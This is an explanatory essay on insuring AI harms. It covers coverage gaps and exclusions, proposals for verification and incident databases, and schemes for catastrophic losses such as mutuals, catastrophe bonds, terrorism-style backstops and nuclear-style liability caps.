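Munich Re's basic product is closer to a guarantee than to liability insurance. If it guaranteed that a bank's property valuation tool would be 95% accurate and the tool was only 90% accurate, the bank could claim even if no one had sued it. Accuracy is easier to measure than the chance of a lawsuit, which makes the risk easier to price. But an accurate tool can still harm people in ways the guarantee does not cover, for example by undervaluing homes in particular neighbourhoods.

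AIUC comes closest to what Lior had in mind. To get cover, a company must meet AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test its systems every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a policyholder in February 2026. It will take years of claims data to establish whether certified agents do less harm than others. AIUC also has to attract customers, which limits how demanding it can make the standard.

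Affirmative cover does not always reach the businesses that most need it. In October 2024 the insurer AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own models, so a company that merely uses ChatGPT does not qualify. Insurers can more easily cover a customer that controls its model, because they can check how the model was built. CFC, a specialist insurer, went further in June 2026 and added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

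### Will the market fill the gaps?

Abraham and Sharkey think AI insurance will grow. Cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover, and they put its US market at $16.6 billion today. They recommend analysing each kind of AI liability separately, so that trouble insuring one kind doesn't cast doubt on the rest. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, is more worried. He argues in a September 2026 paper that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in America, and that they are "regulating by withdrawal" instead of setting standards that businesses could meet to get cover.

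Allen relies on nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, published in 1982 for judging whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five concern the losses: whether they are random, how large the worst and average losses could be, how often they happen, and whether the insurer knows enough about its customers. Two concern the market, which must offer adequate premiums and acceptable limits. The other two are whether the cover is legal and whether it is consistent with public policy.

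The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, applied these criteria to generative AI in October 2025. It found that AI failed three and had significant problems with five more. In his detailed account, Allen says the three failed criteria concern the worst possible loss, the average loss and the insurer's lack of information, but his summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average. The worst possible loss is a problem because one faulty model could harm thousands of insured businesses at once.

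His argument about average losses is weaker because it groups different kinds of losses together. He says one kind of failure, an AI system confidently producing falsehoods, has cost from the C$812 that Air Canada owed over its chatbot's error to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, but Anthropic settled over pirated books. Another of his examples, a $25 million loss at the engineering firm Arup, was a deepfake fraud. Abraham and Sharkey's advice to take each category in turn is better here, because different policies would cover these losses and an insurer would price them separately.

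Allen also cites a Geneva Association table that lists 14 AI risks against eight kinds of insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. Coverage is better than that count suggests, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk and would not expect its employment insurance, for example, to pay for a data breach.

His point about information is better supported. In a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London market, respondents relied mostly on opinion because underwriters collected little data on customers' use of AI. Demand seems less of an obstacle. More than two-thirds of the 600 corporate insurance buyers surveyed by the Geneva Association said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. Their answers didn't commit them to buying it, however, and Michael Brunero of CFC has worried that companies are not taking up the AI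 cover on offer.

Even if Abraham and Sharkey are right about the market, Lior could still be wrong about regulation. Cyber insurance became a large business but, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, did little to improve security. AI insurance could likewise become easy to buy without making AI much safer. Abraham himself is a leading sceptic of regulation by insurance.

Allen makes four recommendations to prevent this:

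1. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should run a database of AI incidents. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, but would have to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
2. State insurance regulators should agree on how broad exclusions may be, map the gaps they leave, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber losses from 2019.
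3. Congress should prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses.
4. Governments should license independent organisations to verify that AI systems meet safety standards, so that insurers need not rely on customers' own assurances.

The database would be useful whichever forecast is right. A deadline for insurers to declare their position would help the accounting firm find out, before a client sued, whether it was covered, though Allen concedes that the deadline would also prompt some new exclusions.

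The verification proposal needs more caution. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, sponsored Allen's paper. Some versions would also reduce companies' liability. A bill in Ohio would presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the verification covers, unless the victim has clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct. The company would therefore have less reason to buy insurance, and its insurer less reason to look for dangers the verifier had missed. Connecticut's milder pilot, due to start in July 2027, gives verification defined weight as evidence in court.

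### When an exclusion restrains AI use

Allen argues that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. His main example is the 2012 sanctions, which cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran's exports fell sharply because nearly all major oil ports require proof of insurance before a ship can dock.

Most businesses that use AI face no equivalent of the port. An exclusion will restrain them if a law, a lender or an important customer requires AI cover and someone checks that they have it. It may also restrain a cautious company with a lot to lose, if it reads its policy. Without such pressure, a business will compare the uninsured risk with what it gains from AI. If the chatbot saves the accounting firm $60,000 a year and its mistakes cost an average of $10,000, the firm will probably keep it. An exclusion is also a crude restraint, because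 it treats a firm that checks its chatbot's answers the same as one that does not.

According to CSIS, 86% of underwriters at Lloyd's think their customers will use more AI over the next two to three years. If insurers also exclude AI from more policies, many of those customers will be using it uninsured.

The accounting firm could try to recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier, but suppliers may limit their liability. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, cap it at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the firm paid $6,000, it would have to cover the other $34,000 itself. If it could not, the client would bear the loss, and no insurer would have reason to investigate why the chatbot got the date wrong.

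## Catastrophic losses and the schemes proposed to insure them

An insurer can easily pay for a chatbot error that costs an accounting client $40,000, but it may be unable to pay if an AI system helps someone shut down a power grid or release a pathogen. In the 2022 article, Lior spends a few pages each on risks that insurers cannot calculate and on the singularity, and she returns to both in her 2023 follow-up.

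### Terrorism and the singularity

A "known unknown" is a danger that insurers know about but cannot put a probability or a cost on. Terrorism is the usual example. The legal scholar Michelle Boardman argued in 2005 that terrorism insurance was not feasible in the United States, because attacks are too rare for insurers to learn from. Lior responds by comparing AI harms to car crashes and workplace injuries, which are common and usually affect one policyholder at a time. If terrorists used AI as a weapon, she would treat the damage as a terrorism loss rather than an AI loss. That classification would not help the developer's insurer if the victims sued the developer.

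Lior is less sure about insuring against the singularity. She classes its dangers as "unknown unknowns", which nobody has yet thought of, and says insurers might be unable to cover them. She still predicts that they will try, because demand would be so strong. An AI system has no assets of its own to pay victims, so she suggests compulsory insurance or a compensation fund, with the law specifying who must contribute. In 2023 she thought the singularity was decades away, if it ever came.

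However, a disaster could happen before the singularity. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* describes how Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model led even some opponents of regulation to consider requiring approval before companies release the most advanced models. The dangers listed in the article include a financial meltdown and infrastructure collapse. Lior allows for harm on this scale. If a technology caused as much damage as a nuclear accident, she would expect the government to pay for losses above a set cap.

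### Why the largest losses are hard to insure

One obstacle to insuring AI is that many policyholders can suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses against chatbot errors, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $5 million claim. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $50 million, and will rarely receive more than 20. But if all the businesses use the same model and one flaw causes all the errors, the insurer will receive no claims in 99 years out of 100 and $5 billion of claims in the remaining year. The average is still $50 million a year, but the bad year would bankrupt an insurer that had planned only for the average.

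Lior suggests reinsurance for catastrophic losses, and hopes that manufacturers will run their products on separate platforms. Reinsurance works well when the reinsurer's other risks, such as earthquakes, are unrelated, but less well if the reinsurer has also covered 20 other insurers whose customers use the same model.

Insurers may also dispute a loss that many policyholders share. In 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukrainian tax software to companies around the world and did more than $10 billion of damage, according to a White House estimate that Lior cites. Insurers refused to pay the drug company Merck because they considered the attack an act of war. Merck won the $1.4 billion dispute in court.

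A loss can also be larger than the developer and its insurers can pay. Trout estimates that even the largest companies, by combining several policies, can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. He puts the surplus of all American property and liability insurers at about $1.1 trillion. The attacks of September 11, 2001, cost insurers $32.5 billion, a record at the time. Trout expects nearly all existing policies to exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so they would probably pay little after an AI catastrophe. Tufts Now reported in May 2026 that the largest AI companies were struggling to buy as much insurance as they wanted.

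Finally, nobody could compensate the victims of some losses. The Bloomberg columnist Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wiped out humanity, there would be no one left to sue. The prospect of paying damages therefore cannot deter a developer from causing extinction.

### A safeguard that the developer would not buy

In an invented example, a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. A safeguard that costs $100 million a year would halve that chance. This would reduce expected harm by 0.05% of $1 trillion, or $500 million a year, which is five times what the safeguard costs. But the developer can lose only its $10 billion. The safeguard reduces its expected loss by 0.05% of that, or $5 million a year, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it.

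| Who stands to lose | Amount at stake | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Worth $100 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | $10 billion | $5 million | No |
| The developer and insurers providing $20 billion of cover | $30 billion | $15 million | No |
| Five such developers sharing all losses | $50 billion | $25 million | No |
| A company with $200 billion to lose | $200 billion | $100 million | Breaks even |
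| Society | $1 trillion | $500 million | Yes |

Even with the most insurance a company can buy, the developer would save far less than the safeguard costs. Compulsory insurance would do more to prevent smaller disasters. If the same developer had a 1.5% yearly chance of causing $20 billion in harm, halving that chance would save it $75 million a year without insurance, too little to justify the safeguard. If it were fully insured and its premium reflected the safeguard, it would save $150 million a year.

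In 2024, Trout and the law professor Gabriel Weil both presented judgment-proof developers as the main problem. Trout changed his mind the next year. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought they could pay $20 billion in damages, though several start-ups could not. He now puts more weight on the other distortions in his model, such as competition and overconfidence. But the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can cover rather than how much damage AI could do, and even Alphabet would find a $1 trillion loss much harder to pay.

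Trout's figures for the start-ups are out of date. In mid-2025 he put Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter alone. But the securities filing behind that report disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, so much of this revenue may not be available to compensate victims.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

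Weil wants developers to pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system caused a smaller accident of a kind associated with catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation for the victim's loss. This approach could work even for the risk of extinction, because the developer would pay beforehand, when courts could still collect the money.

In the example, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, and $990 million of that is beyond what the developer could pay. Suppose the same weakness also causes one minor accident a year on average. Punitive damages of $990 million per accident would make the developer bear that $990 million a year as well. If the safeguard halved the number of minor accidents too, it would save the developer about $500 million a year, as much as it saves society. But if a minor accident happened only once a decade, the damages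 would have to be $9.9 billion, almost everything the developer owns. If it happened once a century, they would have to be $99 billion, which the developer could not pay.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that such punitive damages might violate the constitutional right to due process, that courts' estimates would vary widely, and that developers might prefer to spend money on good lawyers. He also doubts that courts could find enough accidents related to the uninsurable risk. This is a serious problem because punitive damages lose their force if such accidents are rare.

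The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, which Weil co-wrote, proposes wider punitive damages, strict liability for some AI harms, and compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Compulsory insurance helps cover damages that a developer could not pay itself, and gives the insurer a reason to look for warning signs. But several American states, including California and New York, do not let insurers pay punitive damages.

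Insurers might also refuse to sell the cover. Lior recalls that when a 1980 federal law imposed strict and retroactive liability for cleaning up pollution, insurers stopped selling pollution liability insurance. If developers had to buy a policy that nobody sold, the requirement would amount to a ban.

### A mandate for catastrophes only

Trout's 2025 article proposes a narrower requirement. Only the few frontier AI developers would have to buy insurance, and only against specified catastrophes. Their policies would need coverage limits of about $2 billion or more, and could not exclude chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, failures of critical infrastructure, or losses from the widespread use of AI agents.

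Developers could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer that covers only its own parent company. Large corporations often use captives to satisfy insurance laws because doing so lets them avoid an outside insurer's markup and share less information. A captive is unlikely to resist if its parent wants to take more risk. Trout adds that if the largest developers insured themselves this way, smaller ones might find no insurer willing to cover them.

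Insurers told Trout that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of this cover for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the market to fail above $500 million, so he would press developers to form a mutual and threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they did not. In such an association, insurers share a risk that none wants to take alone, sometimes because the state forces them to. Trout expects a mutual to charge less because it would return any surplus to its members, and he expects it to borrow engineers from them. Rajiv Dattani of AIUC also proposed a mutual of frontier developers in September 2026.

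The amounts are small next to the trillion-dollar example. For $2 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce expected claims by only $1 million a year. However, an insurer's caution could make up for some of the missing incentive. A premium of 10% of the limit would be $200 million, and if the insurer halved it for a developer with the safeguard, the $100 million saved would cover the safeguard's full cost. The reduction in expected claims would not justify such a discount by itself, so the insurer would have to believe that the safeguard also removed much of its own uncertainty.

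A mutual gives its members another reason to be careful, because each pays for the others' mistakes and can demand to know what they are doing. The nuclear operators' mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, where they inspect one another's plants and share good practices. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive by taking warnings the company had ignored to its board and the federal regulator.

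AI developers may be less willing to cooperate than power companies, which can usually show each other their safety methods without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They might also agree on lenient standards, or on standards that only they could afford. If two or three members ran similar models with the same flaw, the mutual could face all their claims at once.

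### Catastrophe bonds

In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, published by AI Frontiers in January 2026, Reti and Weil proposed raising money from investors instead. A developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell investors a catastrophe bond and hold their money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a regular "coupon", which works like an insurance premium. If an AI disaster met the contract's definition of a catastrophe (the "trigger"), some or all of the investors' money would go towards the losses. Otherwise they would get it back when the bond ended. Regulators could make a minimum amount of this cover a condition of a developer's licence.

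The bond can cover losses too large for insurers because investors as a whole have far more money than the insurance industry. Investors also put up the money at the start, so the payout does not depend on whether the developer is solvent after the disaster. Reti and Weil want to structure the bonds to encourage higher safety standards. Lowering the coupon when a developer adopts a good safeguard would do this, provided investors had some way to judge the safeguard.

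The main difficulty with a catastrophe bond for AI is choosing the trigger, the event that makes the bond pay. A hurricane bond can pay when wind speeds reach a certain level, which weather stations measure within hours. A bond that paid when an AI system caused $10 billion in damage might not pay for years, until courts decided whether AI was responsible. A bond with a simpler trigger, such as the failure of a power grid after an attack that used AI, would pay faster but might not cover a disaster that took another form. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely move the stock market. A major AI disaster probably would, so investors could lose money on their shares and bonds at the same time.

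### The government as insurer

Governments can cover larger losses than insurers can, and Lior's model for insuring AI is the American terrorism insurance programme. Before the attacks of September 2001, insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies for free. Afterwards they excluded it or charged far more, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. In response, Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002, which made the government a reinsurer.

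The version of the terrorism insurance programme that Lior describes applies once insurers have paid $200 million for an attack. Each insurer bears losses up to 20% of its previous year's premiums, and the government repays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in premiums the previous year and $700 million in claims would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the other $500 million, or $300 million. Insurers and the government together pay at most $100 billion a year. The programme restored cover, as many insurers dropped their terrorism exclusions in return for an extra premium.

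A similar programme for AI would help with losses that many policyholders suffer at once. It would not make developers more careful unless insurers used it to set conditions. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance, and a developer that paid nothing for public protection would still save only $5 million from the safeguard. AI Frontiers suggests copying the programme's yearly "data call", in which insurers tell the government what cover they have sold. Officials could learn from this data before a disaster happens.

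In a 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that anyone training a model above a set size pay the government a fee directly, based on the chance that the model would cause a disaster. In the example, a fee for the harm beyond the developer's assets would be $990 million a year without the safeguard and $495 million with it, so the developer would buy the safeguard. The government could not compensate anyone after human extinction, but the fee would still work as a tax on the danger, and developers could pay less by making their models safer.

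The danger is hard to estimate, so Trout would survey experts, including the developers' own, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If 30% of experts say that a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the group expected only 10% to say so, those experts earn a bonus. In theory, experts do best by answering honestly if they believe most others will. Developers would still want to understate the danger they pose, so Trout suggests leaving a developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee.

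Experts who answer honestly can still be wrong, and small probabilities are hard to tell apart. If they put the chance of disaster at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be $99 million and the safeguard would save only about $50 million. An estimate of 1% would raise the fee to $9.9 billion, which would ruin the developer. Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing.

He would spend the fees partly on safety research, with public money matching what developers contribute. His formula adds the square roots of the contributions to a project and squares the total. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but only $4 million if one developer gave the whole $4 million. The formula therefore favours research that several developers find useful, though it also gives a developer an incentive to disguise one contribution as several.

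### What the nuclear precedent shows

When the US government first allowed commercial nuclear power, utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made them carry insurance, directed claims to the plant's operator, and had the government cover losses beyond the insurance. Insurers pooled their money in an association, American Nuclear Insurers. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes a similar arrangement for AI, including medical AI and self-driving cars.

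*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adapts the nuclear liability model to AI catastrophes and near misses. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable for them, up to a legal cap. Making one company liable avoids years of argument over who was at fault and lets insurers commit all their money to that company's policy. Nuclear law makes the plant's operator liable, but Trout would choose the company that built the AI model because he thinks it can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Businesses that deployed a model recklessly would then have less reason to worry about a catastrophe.

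A cap on damages makes insurance affordable but can leave victims without full compensation. Lior gives the example of a 2008 train crash in Chatsworth, California. Federal law limited the damages to $200 million, but the judge thought the victims should have received at least $264 million. She argues that legislators who set a cap should make someone, probably the government, pay the damages above it.

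Nuclear insurers seem to distinguish safer plants from more dangerous ones. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect each site and adds a surcharge for poor results. The surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with the industry's safety index, which is usually private. But the correlation does not show that the insurers found dangers the regulator had missed, or that their surcharges made the plants safer.

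Trout's most striking evidence comes from a 1981 study that used premiums to infer how often insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core. Their implied estimate was about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the government's was once in 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, the insurers' estimate would mean an accident about every four years, compared with every 200 under the government's. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

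This counts against the view that insurers cannot price a danger without many past losses. But premiums also include a margin for uncertainty, as Trout notes elsewhere, so the insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed. Caution would still be useful with AI, especially if developers were as optimistic as the government had been about reactors, but it would not help an insurer judge which of two models was more dangerous.

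AI risks are also harder for insurers to assess than nuclear ones. A reactor stays in one place for decades, and engineers can study how its pumps and valves fail. But AI developers replace their models within months, and anyone can copy a published model. An article from the Institute for Law & AI warns that insurers will probably never have a large set of incidents to learn from for dangers such as AI-assisted chemical or biological attacks. Even after decades of experience with nuclear power, the most that insurers will cover is not substantially more than in 1957, adjusted for inflation.

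Congress created the nuclear scheme while the industry was still young, but created the terrorism scheme only after an attack. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report on catastrophic risks but doesn't require them to insure against those risks. In September 2026, CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a backstop for AI modelled on the nuclear scheme.
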